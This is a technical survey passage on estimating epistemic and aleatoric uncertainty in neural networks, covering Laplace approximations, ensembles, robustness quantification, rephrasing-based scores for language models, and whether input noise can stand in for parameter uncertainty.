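The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, it is approximately a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*$ with covariance $\Sigma_\theta=H^{-1}$. The data determine the parameters closely in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small change would spoil the fit, and only loosely in flat directions, where many values fit about equally well.

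In the one-parameter example, suppose the training data are 25 measurements at $x=2$, with output noise of standard deviation 0.5. With no prior information, the curvature is $25\times2^2/0.5^2=400$, so the parameter variance is $1/400=0.0025$, as assumed above. If the test input moves from 3 to 30, $J_\theta$ rises to 30 and the parameter term rises from 0.0225 to 2.25, because a small error in the slope changes the prediction more far from the data. $J_x$ is still 2, so the input term stays at 0.04, and a score based on adding noise to the input would be the same for both test inputs.

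*On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) shows how the parameter term depends on where the training data lie. The simplest case is a model that divides the inputs into bins and fits one constant to each. If the prior has little influence, the parameter variance in a bin with $n$ examples is the output noise variance divided by $n$, just as for an ordinary average. The function is flat inside each bin, so a small input change within a bin doesn't change the output, whether the bin holds one example or a thousand.

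For smoother models, including a neural network with two hidden units, Williams and colleagues found that the parameter variance was roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. They warn that this holds at best where data are plentiful, and that noise in the recorded outputs causes much more error there. They include this output noise in the error bar as a separate term. Output noise is also part of aleatoric uncertainty, but neither term in the joint formula covers it.

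Bayesian methods generally assumed that the inputs contained no noise. In *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty*, Wright (1999) dropped this assumption. He used the Laplace approximation to show that small, symmetric input noise adds a term to the usual error bar, and that this term depends on the noise variance. In the joint formula, $J_x\Sigma_xJ_x^\top$ is such a term. Wright's method requires a model of the noise process, whereas a perturbation test can use any noise that works well.

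In *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000) tested the approach on a noisy sine wave and on satellite radar measurements used to predict winds at the sea surface. They also treated the noise-free input as an unknown and sampled it jointly with the network's weights. This let them recover the relation between the noise-free input and the output from noisy measurements.

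Adams and Venturi use the joint formula for networks that forecast a system step by step, with each output becoming the next input. The input error and parameter error may be independent at the start, but not after one step, because the uncertain parameters helped produce the new input. In the one-parameter example, the first output is about 6 with a variance of 0.0625, and its covariance with the parameter is $J_\theta\Sigma_\theta=0.0075$. At the second step, $J_x$ is 2 and $J_\theta$ is 6. The input term is 0.25, the parameter term is 0.09, and the two cross terms add 0.18. The total variance is therefore 0.52, whereas assuming independence would give 0.34.

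Adams and Venturi also tested the cross terms, the covariance between state and parameters, on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system they represented with 200 variables. When they left these terms out, they substantially underestimated the variance. Keeping the terms took about 48 gigabytes of memory for 100 simulated trajectories. On the Lorenz-63 system, which has three variables, their method closely matched the mean and covariance from 3,000 runs of the full network. To keep the method stable, they had to convert the accumulated variance into new sample points every 20 steps.

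These experiments show that one can carry a given $\Sigma_\theta$ through a network, but not how to find the right one. Adams and Venturi based $\Sigma_\theta$ on how much the parameters fluctuated over the last 30 passes through the training data. For Lorenz-63, they multiplied the standard deviations by 100 so that parameter uncertainty would contribute noticeably to the total.

### Estimating the parameter term in a large network

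For a network with millions of parameters, the Hessian is too large to invert. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the computation needed for the Laplace approximation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The paper also notes that drawing parameter settings from the resulting Gaussian and running the network with each is known to cause severe underfitting. Replacing the network with its first-order approximation in the parameters reduces the problem in practice, and the output variance is then $J_\theta H^{-1}J_\theta^\top$, the second term of the joint formula.

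*Variation Due to Regularization Tractably Recovers Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) obtains this variance without computing the Hessian, but requires some extra training. The method adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the network's own prediction at $x$ to the training loss and finds the new minimum. This shifts the parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}J_\theta^\top$, which shifts the prediction by $-\varepsilon J_\theta H^{-1}J_\theta^\top$. Dividing the size of the prediction's shift by $\varepsilon$ gives the Laplace variance.

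The parameter term therefore also measures robustness. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* describes an equivalent derivation that tests how robust a model is to a change in its prediction at a given input, while keeping the training loss as low as possible. The prediction is uncertain if it can change a lot with only a small increase in training loss. The input stays fixed, and the training data limit how far the prediction can move.

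Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, propose a family of estimates that require less computation. Each has the form $J_\theta\Sigma J_\theta^\top$, with $\Sigma$ built from the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix or both. In their experiments, they keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per parameter. An uncertainty estimate takes about one gradient computation per input. The method doubles memory use but requires no extra training, while an ensemble of $K$ networks requires $K$ times as much memory and computation, both in training and when running the model.

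The same $\Sigma$ gives a standard deviation for any quantity calculated from the network's output. Suppose a model estimates one-year survival at 95%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the same rate applies every year, ten-year survival is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Its derivative with respect to the one-year rate is $10\times0.95^9\approx6.3$, so the ten-year estimate has a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points.

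Schmitt and colleagues tested Delta Variances on a smaller version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2013 and estimated the uncertainty of forecasts for rainfall, wind power and extreme heat between 2018 and 2021. Ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, but Delta Variances came close and required the least computation. The researchers had no true values of epistemic uncertainty to compare with, so they checked how well each estimate predicted forecast errors, which also have aleatoric causes.

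Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, estimate uncertainty by adding noise to the parameters of a trained classifier. In their theoretical analysis, they disturb the network partway through training and then let training finish. They derive an upper bound on how much this can change the final output at a new input, provided the network fits the training data well with or without the disturbance. The bound relies on several assumptions, including that the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters during training. It grows with the distance between the parameter gradient at the new input and the closest gradient at any training input.

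TULiP estimates this bound without the training data. It runs the network ten times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005 on every parameter, and once more with the parameters moved along the line from their average starting values to their trained values. It then uses the size of the bound to set how far to spread the ten noisy predictions, and takes the entropy of their average as the score. It needs about a dozen runs per input and a small set of familiar inputs for calibration.

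Adding noise of equal size to every parameter measures only the length of the parameter gradient. Some methods for language models also use this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient was only slightly longer for out-of-distribution images. Detection improved when they also measured along the line from the parameters' starting values to their trained values, which carries some information about training. For images very unlike the training data, AUROC improved by over 15%.

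Zhang and colleagues compared TULiP with eleven other detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark for finding out-of-distribution images. On images fairly similar to the training data, TULiP had the highest AUROC for three of the four training sets, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the fourth highest for CIFAR-100. The entropy of the unaltered network's prediction was almost as good a detector, with an AUROC 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than TULiP's. The entropy of an averaged prediction also measures total uncertainty, so an ambiguous photograph can get a high score even if every plausible network agrees that it is ambiguous.

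### Distant settings that fit the data equally well

The Laplace approximation describes the loss around a single minimum, but a neural network's loss usually has many minima, so equally plausible parameter settings can be far apart. Deep ensembles search for such settings by training each network from a different random starting point.

Schweighofer and colleagues argue that ensembles miss many parameter settings that fit the training data well but make different predictions. Training by gradient descent first picks up the input features that correlate most strongly with the right answer, so separately trained networks tend to rely on the same features and make similar predictions. In one of their illustrations, some parameter settings that fit the training data well assign a test point to a third class. An ensemble never does, and neither does Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on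 after training to produce varied predictions.

Their method, QUAM, searches for these settings directly. For a test input $x$ and a parameter change $\delta$, it solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(p(y\mid x,\theta^*),\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\log p(\theta^*\mid\mathcal{D})-\log p(\theta^*+\delta\mid\mathcal{D})\le\gamma,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\gamma$ limits how much less plausible the new setting may be. Schweighofer and colleagues call the result an adversarial model. It is a rival to the trained network, whereas an adversarial example is an altered input. They then sample parameter settings around the rivals they have found, and weight these samples to estimate the average disagreement $U_e$. They report that QUAM outperforms earlier methods on difficult image tasks. The price is a separate optimization for each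 test input, with access to the training data to check the fit.

CUPID looks for the largest feature change that keeps the output the same. QUAM does almost the reverse, looking for the largest output change that keeps the fit to the training data about the same. QUAM's constraint directly represents how much the data leave undetermined, whereas CUPID's training loss doesn't depend on whether another network fits the data equally well.

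### Test-time augmentation as aleatoric uncertainty

The rotations and flips that Mi and colleagues use are a form of test-time augmentation. Others had already used this technique for a different purpose, to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Ayhan and Berens (2018) did so in *Test-time Data Augmentation for Estimation of Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, where "heteroscedastic" means that the uncertainty varies from input to input. Guotai Wang and colleagues (2019) did the same for networks that outline organs and tumors in medical scans, in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation*.

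Guotai Wang and colleagues treat a scan as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same patient. The patient could have lain at a slightly different angle, for example, or the scan could have contained different noise. They draw alternative scans from assumed distributions of angles, positions, sizes and noise, run the network on each, and treat the variation in the outputs as aleatoric uncertainty. They use dropout to estimate uncertainty about the parameters.

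In the joint formula, this variation is $J_x\Sigma_xJ_x^\top$, with $\Sigma_x$ chosen to resemble real differences between scans. Wang and Ji add noise to an image in much the same way and call the variation in the predictions epistemic. Guotai Wang and colleagues treat the altered input as a scan that the machine might really have produced, while Wang and Ji treat it as a substitute for a change in the parameters.

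The aleatoric interpretation fits the joint formula better, but it isn't always right, because training also affects $J_x$. If a network was trained only on upright scans, its output may vary a lot when a scan is tilted. Training it on tilted scans could remove most of that variation, and uncertainty that more data would reduce is epistemic by definition. The input term can therefore include some epistemic uncertainty even when $\Sigma_x$ is realistic.

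Accounting for uncertain parameters doesn't automatically account for uncertain inputs either. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) gave networks two inputs, the measured values and the standard deviation of their noise. They increased the noise to see whether the outputs became less confident. On a toy problem with two classes of points, ensembles responded clearly, as did Flipout, a method that learns a Gaussian for each parameter. Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods hardly responded. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich conclude from all their tests, which included small pictures of clothing, that only ensembles are reliable, and only to a certain extent.

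### The posteriors are approximations too

The joint formula has a separate term for parameter uncertainty, but that term is only as accurate as its $\Sigma_\theta$. Schmitt and colleagues concede that the Bayesian assumptions behind their formula typically don't hold for neural networks, so they also derive it in other ways. For instance, with the inverse Hessian as $\Sigma$, the formula measures how far a prediction would move if an adversary added one example to the training data. That derivation needs milder assumptions, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a posterior variance.

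Simplifying $\Sigma_\theta$ can also remove the information that makes it useful. Take a model $f=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ whose training inputs all have $x_1=x_2=1$. The data determine the sum of the two parameters well but reveal nothing about their difference. If the data contribute a curvature of 100 along each parameter and the prior contributes 1, then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

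At the familiar input $(1,1)$, the full Laplace variance is about 0.01. At $(1,-1)$, where the output depends on the undetermined difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$, it is 2, about 200 times as large. If we keep only the diagonal of $H$, as practical methods often do with such matrices, the variance is about 0.02 at both inputs. Adding noise to the input can't distinguish them either, since $J_x=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ everywhere. An ensemble could distinguish them only if its members start with different values of $\theta_1-\theta_2$ and training preserves those differences.

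## The case for robustness as its own measure of reliability

Adding noise to the input and fitting a posterior over the parameters are both attempts to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. If every estimate rests on doubtful assumptions, one could instead ask how wrong the model would have to be before its prediction changed. The answer can help people decide which predictions to trust, even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

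### How much error a prediction can survive

This approach comes from research on imprecise probabilities, which works with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) named it in *Robustness quantification*. For them, epistemic uncertainty includes any difference between the probabilities a classifier has learned and the true probabilities in the setting where it is used. Such a difference can come from too little training data, a wrong assumption in the model, or a move to a new setting, such as another hospital. Without labeled cases from the new hospital, nobody can tell how large the difference is, but one can calculate how large it would have to be to change the prediction.

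The calculation leaves the input alone and changes the model's probability distribution. Detavernier and De Bock work with generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability $p(c,f)$ for each class $c$ together with each combination of features $f$, and predict the class with the highest joint probability. To perturb the distribution, they replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with an arbitrary distribution $p^*$:

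$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,p^*.$$

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some $p^*$ can stop the predicted class from being the sole favorite. The most damaging $p^*$ puts all its probability on the runner-up class with exactly these features. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, the runner-up draws level when $\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$, which gives the global measure

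$$r_{\text{glob}}=\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

With joint probabilities of 0.30 and 0.04, the gap is 0.26 and the robustness is about 0.21. If this combination of features were a hundred times rarer but the two classes kept the same proportions, the robustness would be about 0.003. The global measure is therefore low for unusual combinations of features, even when the classifier strongly favors one class.

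The local measure depends on the type of classifier. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so it multiplies the probability of the class by a separate probability for each feature. Detavernier and De Bock contaminate each of these factors by the same $\varepsilon$, and the perturbed model is still a naive Bayes classifier. With $t=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $\hat c$ for the predicted class, a rival class $c$ draws level when

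$$\big(p(c)+t\big)\prod_i\big(p(f_i\mid c)+t\big)=p(\hat c,f).$$

Suppose there is one feature, and the joint probabilities above come from $0.6\times0.5=0.30$ and $0.4\times0.1=0.04$. The equation then gives $t\approx0.32$, so the local robustness is about 0.24.

These factors are the classifier's parameters, so the local measure is closer to a test of parameter changes than of input changes. Unlike a posterior, it doesn't depend on how tightly the data constrain the parameters. A feature probability of 0.5 may come from 5 cases out of 10 or from 5,000 out of 10,000. The robustness is the same either way, although the second estimate is far less uncertain.

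Lassance and De Bock (2026) state in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* that a prediction is the best anyone could make from the given features if its robustness is greater than the distance between the learned distribution and the true one. Both distributions then give the same class, but there is no guarantee that the true distribution is that close.

They also extend the method to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, which would include most neural network classifiers. They measure the distance between two distributions by how much the odds of any two events differ. The robustness then depends only on the probabilities of the two most likely classes, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

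$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}.$$

If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture of a pizza a 99% probability of being a cat, this robustness is about 0.99. With two classes, the formula ranks inputs in the same order as the top probability, so it adds nothing to the classifier's confidence. With more classes, the order can differ. For example, a top probability of 40% with a runner-up at 4% gives 0.9, while 55% against 45% gives 0.18. Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure may favor overconfident predictions, and recommend first calibrating the classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right.

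### Rejecting the least reliable predictions

Researchers test such measures by rejecting a classifier's predictions one at a time, starting with those the measure ranks least reliable, and tracking the accuracy of the rest. If two of ten predictions are wrong and the measure ranks those two as the least reliable, accuracy rises from 80% to 89% after the first rejection and to 100% after the second. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, and the area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

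In their 2026 comparison, Detavernier and De Bock ran this test on 14 public datasets, including bank marketing records and breast cancer cases. They compared robustness with uncertainty measures that included the entropy of the classifier's prediction and the mutual information from an ensemble of ten classifiers. For the naive Bayes classifier, the local robustness measure had the largest area on 6 datasets, while no uncertainty measure led on more than 3. The global measure led on none. For generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability distribution, the local measure led on 7.

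To increase epistemic uncertainty, Detavernier and De Bock then trained the naive Bayes classifier on only 50 cases and replaced each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time. The local measure now did best on 9 of the 14 datasets. On Australian credit applications, its area was 0.861, against 0.828 for the best uncertainty measure. On a set of heart scans, it was still clearly worse, at 0.913 against 0.955. The overall pattern fits their argument, because uncertainty estimates should be least accurate when the training data are scarce and misleading.

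A later test gave less clear results. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared three ways of perturbing the local probabilities on 11 datasets. For generative forests, the best robustness measure had an average area of 0.880, against 0.877 for the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. But when they kept only the most reliable tenth of the predictions, the epistemic measure did better, with 91.7% accuracy against 90.5%. They declined to name a best measure. Robustness had the practical advantage of requiring no retraining.

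If robustness and uncertainty capture different things, combining them should help. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, ranked the predictions by each measure and took a weighted average of each prediction's two ranks, choosing the weight on the training data. For the breast cancer data, the area was 0.9968 with entropy alone, 0.9961 with global robustness alone and 0.9978 with both. The difference in area is small, but after rejecting the least reliable 10% of cases, fewer than half as many errors remained with the combined ranking as with entropy alone. On most of the 14 datasets, combining robustness with entropy came first or a close second.

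The gain was less consistent with other measures. When the combination used the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, neither it nor that measure alone was clearly better. In the 2026 comparison, the weight chosen for combining generative forests with local robustness was 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, so the method usually used only one of the two measures.

All of this evidence comes from small tables of data. The datasets in the 2026 comparison had between 148 and 3,000 cases, and Detavernier and De Bock removed continuous features. Lassance and De Bock allowed continuous features and larger datasets, but used only classifiers built from decision trees. None of these experiments involved a neural network, and computing the local measure for one would require a new method. Detavernier and De Bock suggest developing such a method for image classification.

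### Input changes that shouldn't affect the answer

Robustness to input changes can also be useful without any claim about parameters. For a given level of input noise, Levene and Harris find the smallest limit that a network's mean squared error on a test set stays below with 95% probability. They add that robustness is uninformative when the network is inaccurate to begin with.

Their measure requires knowing the right answers. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how to detect some errors without them, by changing the input in ways that should not change the answer. If a language model gives different answers when a question is reworded, some of those answers must be wrong.

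For numerical answers, this puts a floor under the error. Let $X'$ be a randomly chosen version of the question, $\hat f(X')$ the model's answer and $a$ the right answer to every version. Each error is the answer's deviation from the average answer plus the gap between the average answer and $a$. Squaring this and averaging over the versions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X')-a)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(X')]+\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(X')]-a\big)^2\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}[\hat f(X')],$$

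because the deviations average to zero and the cross term disappears. Suppose a model gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 300 meters for two wordings and 330 meters for two others. The variance is 225, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is at least 15 meters, whatever the true height.

The inequality only sets a floor on the error. If the model outputs 300 meters for every wording, the floor is zero but the answer is still 30 meters too low, so agreement doesn't prove correctness. Language models sometimes repeat a wrong answer with confidence. The floor also applies to the average error over all the wordings, so the answer to the original question may be right even if the others vary.

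Song and colleagues prove a related result about small changes to a numerical input $x_0$. Let $f^*$ be the true function and $\hat f$ the model's approximation of it. They draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and remove the part that points along the gradient of $f^*$, so that what remains has no first-order effect on the right answer. For small $\sigma$, the variance of the model's output is then

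$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x')]\approx\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla\hat f(x_0)\rVert^2\sin^2\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^*$. To first order, the output changes only through the part of the model's gradient at right angles to the true gradient, and that part has length $\lVert\nabla\hat f(x_0)\rVert\sin\phi$.

For example, suppose the true function is $x_1$ and the model has learned $x_1+0.5x_2$. Song and colleagues' test changes only $x_2$ and gives a variance of $0.25\sigma^2$, all of which comes from the model's mistaken use of $x_2$. Wang and Ji's noise changes both inputs, so it would give $1.25\sigma^2$ for this model and $\sigma^2$ even for a perfect one, because the output should respond to $x_1$. But if the model has learned $3x_1$, Song and colleagues' test gives zero, although the model's output is three times the correct value.

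Neither result involves the parameters, so neither needs an argument linking input changes to parameter changes. Both do require knowing which input changes preserve the right answer. With language, it is hard to guarantee that an edit does so, even when a program is designed to make only small edits. In one example from Song and colleagues, the program replaces "golfer" with "driver" or "medalist" in a question about which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982. A different answer to the rewritten question might be reasonable.

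Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is too simple to model a language model realistically. Their score, Inv-Entropy, uses similarities between texts instead of a variance. They take a question and several rephrasings, collect the model's answers, and compute how similar the questions are to each other and how similar the answers are. These similarities define a random walk that steps from one answer to a similar answer, and then from the question behind that answer to a similar question. They calculate the score from the probabilities that the walk ends at the question where it began. They also ask each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They treat variation between repeats as aleatoric and variation between rephrasings as epistemic.

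They tested the score on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with nine rephrasings of each question. The score had the highest AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on all five datasets, from 0.695 on school mathematics problems to 0.788 on trivia questions. Its lead over the best earlier method was 0.01 to 0.06 on four of them, with margins of error around 0.05. The lead was large only on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, at 0.780 against 0.648. Without the repeated answers, the AUROC on MMLU fell to 0.604, so rephrasing alone doesn't explain that lead.

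Song and colleagues also checked whether the score rises with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased the score for 76% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset. This test doesn't depend on correct answers, but temperature changes the randomness of the output and not what the model has learned, so the test reveals little about epistemic uncertainty.

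### The radius depends on the training run

A robust radius is easier to defend as a fact about one network than as a measure of what the training data leave unknown. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the starting parameters. They stopped each training run when the network reached a set accuracy. For 100 test images, they then used the program α,β-CROWN to try to prove that changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ could not alter the predicted class, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

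On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks had an average accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At $\epsilon=0.007$, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and as much as 11.8 points for certified robustness.

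The MNIST figure depends partly on the radius $\epsilon$ that Le and Cao chose. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the radius, about a seventh of its size. Some of the variation may also come from how easily the program can analyze each network, since an image counts as certified only if the program completes the proof in time.

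Even so, the result is a problem for using the radius to measure epistemic uncertainty. All ten networks had the same design and training data, and fit the data about equally well. Epistemic uncertainty about an image is therefore the same for all ten, but the radius depends on which one is trained. Averaging the radius over several networks would reduce this dependence, but would require training an ensemble.

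The radius could still rank images consistently if changing the seed made every image more robust or every image less robust. To see whether a network that is robust on some images is also robust on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, counted how many in each half were certified as robust for each network, and correlated the two counts across networks. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every $\epsilon$ they tried. For the Mars photographs, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, which suggests that the seed also affected which images were robust.

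## When an input change can reproduce a parameter change

Robustness to input changes can measure epistemic uncertainty only if it is linked to the parameters, though it can be useful without that link. The main attempt to provide the link is Proposition 3.3 of Wang and Ji, the claim that small input changes and small parameter changes can reproduce each other's effect on the output. Checking this takes little more than linear algebra. Changing the parameters can almost always reproduce the effect of an input change, but the reverse isn't always possible. Even when every change has a match, adding noise to the input generally doesn't spread the output in the same way as sampling parameters from the posterior.

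### From an input change to a weight change

A dense layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so each unit has its own weight for every input value. If the input changes by $\Delta x$, the layer's weighted sums change by $W\Delta x$. A weight change $\Delta W$ has the same effect at $x$ if $\Delta W\,x=W\Delta x$. For any $x$ other than zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\Delta x\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

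Multiplying the right side by $x$ gives $W\Delta x$, because $x^\top x=\lVert x\rVert^2$. The match is exact, even for a large $\Delta x$. The later layers receive the same values either way and return the same output.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that this is the smallest weight change that reproduces the sums, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They wanted to explain how a language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the earlier text shifts the vector that enters a dense layer. They removed the earlier text and changed the weights to make up for the missing shift. They tested an extended version of the formula, which also changes biases, on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems. Each block's outputs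 in the original and modified networks agreed to about one part in a million.

Wang and Ji instead rescale each weight separately. In the earlier example with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 4 and 5, their method matches an increase of 0.4 in the first input by raising the first weight by 0.2. The formula above raises the two weights by about 0.08 and 0.10, which adds the same 0.8 to the weighted sum. Wang and Ji call their weight-by-weight condition necessary and sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because only the weighted sums have to match.

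Rescaling a weight has no effect if the input value it multiplies is zero, so Wang and Ji's construction can't reproduce noise on a black background pixel with the value 0. The formula above can, as long as at least one pixel in the image is nonzero.

Both constructions assume a dense first layer, but the image classifiers in Wang and Ji's experiments start with a convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. In the MNIST classifier, each filter has 16 weights and fits into 625 positions on a 28-by-28 image. To reproduce an arbitrary input change at this layer, 16 weight changes would have to satisfy 625 equations, one for each position. The same problem arises with one weight and two pixels. If the weight is 2 and the pixels are 1 and 3, the layer's outputs are 2 and 6. Raising the first pixel to 1.1 changes the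 outputs to 2.2 and 6. A weight of 2.2 would match the first output but raise the second to 6.6.

The exact match can still happen at a later dense layer. Wang and Ji's classifiers end in a dense layer, and an input change shifts the features entering that layer from $h$ to $h+\Delta h$. Replacing $x$ and $\Delta x$ with $h$ and $\Delta h$ in the formula gives the matching weight change. Liew and colleagues similarly place the match in the last block of a language model, but they claim it only to first order and near the original input. A fully convolutional network, like the one Xu and Fan use to sharpen photographs, has no dense layer where this match could be made.

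### One weight change, one input

The matching weight change depends on $x$. At another input $x'$, the same $\Delta W$ shifts the weighted sums by

$$\Delta W\,x'=\frac{x^\top x'}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,W\Delta x.$$

The shift doubles if $x'$ is twice $x$ and is zero if $x'$ is at right angles to $x$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the formula to every position in a text and every block of a transformer, but each position needs its own weight change.

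Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no fixed weight change can represent a prompt exactly. They used least squares to fit one approximate weight change to as many as 100 sample inputs. On regression problems, the approximation became more accurate on new inputs as the number of samples grew. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) uses a similar approximation because recomputing an exact weight change for every token (a word or piece of a word) would be impractical.

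The dependence on $x$ is a serious problem for measuring epistemic uncertainty. A draw from the posterior is one parameter setting that applies to all inputs, and its probability depends on how well it fits the whole training set. The exchange formula doesn't involve the training set, so we can't use it to judge whether the matching weight change is plausible.

The earlier model $f=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ was trained only on inputs with $x_1=x_2=1$. If both trained weights are 1, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 at every input. At the familiar input $(1,1)$, the smallest weight change with the same effect adds 0.05 to both weights. Its length is about 0.07, which is one posterior standard deviation in that direction. At the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$, the smallest such change adds 0.05 to $\theta_1$ and subtracts 0.05 from $\theta_2$. It has the same length, but the posterior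 standard deviation in that direction is 1, about 14 times as large. The same input noise produces the same spread of outputs at both inputs, so that spread doesn't reflect the difference in posterior uncertainty.

### From a parameter change to an input change

Wang and Ji's method relies on the opposite exchange, since they start with parameter noise and want to replace it with input noise. To first order, a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ has a matching input change if some $\Delta x$ solves

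$$J_x\,\Delta x=J_\theta\,\Delta\theta.$$

The equation has a solution for every $\Delta\theta$ exactly when the range of $J_x$ (the set of vectors it can produce) contains the range of $J_\theta$. In other words, input changes must be able to move the output in every direction that parameter changes can.

Wang and Ji's condition, that the rows of $J_x$ are linearly independent, guarantees that an input change can reproduce the effect of a parameter change, but it is slightly stricter than necessary. A ten-class classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the ten rows can't be independent. The changes caused by adjusting the parameters also add up to zero, so nine independent rows are enough.

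Having more inputs than outputs doesn't guarantee a solution. The simplest failure occurs when $J_x$ is zero. For example, if $y=wx$ and $w=0$, the output is 0 at every input. Raising $w$ to 0.1 changes the output to $0.1x$. But while $w=0$, no input change of any size can affect the output, so the first-order approximation isn't the cause of the failure.

The same problem arises in flat regions of more complicated functions. For $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)+b$, the output near $x=0$ is $b$. Small input noise there doesn't change the output, so the score is zero no matter how uncertain the data leave $b$.

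A matrix can also be rank-deficient without being zero. Suppose a network has one input and two outputs, $\theta_1x$ and $\theta_2x$, with $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=2$ and $x=1$. The second output stays twice the first when the input changes. Raising only $\theta_1$ to 1.1 gives outputs of 1.1 and 2, which no input can produce with the original parameters.

Networks that enlarge images always have this limitation. If a network doubles an image's width and height, it returns four times as many values as it receives, so $J_x$ can't have independent rows. Similarly, if all information passes through a layer of only three units, input changes can move the output in at most three independent directions, while parameters after that layer may be able to move it in more.

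When $J_x$ is close to losing rank, a solution $\Delta x$ exists but may be very large. Proposition 3.3 guarantees a small $\Delta x$ when $\Delta\theta$ is small enough. But the posterior determines the size of $\Delta\theta$, so the matching $\Delta x$ may be too large for the first-order approximation to be accurate.

### How much noise would match the posterior

If every parameter change has a matching input change, Gaussian input changes can match Gaussian parameter noise, as Wang and Ji argue, but the covariance of these input changes depends on both Jacobians. For a single output, the smallest matching $\Delta x$ lies along the gradient $J_x$. Wang and Ji's noise has the same variance in every direction, so most of it is perpendicular to that gradient and has no first-order effect on the output.

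The unused directions would do no harm if the output still had the right variance. In the joint variance formula, which Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, also derive, input noise contributes $\sigma^2\lVert J_x\rVert^2$ to a single output and the posterior contributes $J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top$. These are equal only if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{J_\theta\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_\theta^\top}{\lVert J_x\rVert^2}.$$

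The numerator is the parameter variance that the noise is supposed to measure, so anyone who could calculate the right $\sigma$ for an input would already know that variance and wouldn't need the noise. The right $\sigma$ also changes from one input to the next, whereas Wang and Ji use one value for a whole dataset.

Their score measures KL divergence instead of variance, but it still requires the same $\sigma$. If a two-class classifier outputs the log-odds and gives one class probability $p$, a small perturbation produces an average KL divergence of about $\tfrac12p(1-p)$ times the variance of the output. This factor is the same for input noise and parameter noise.

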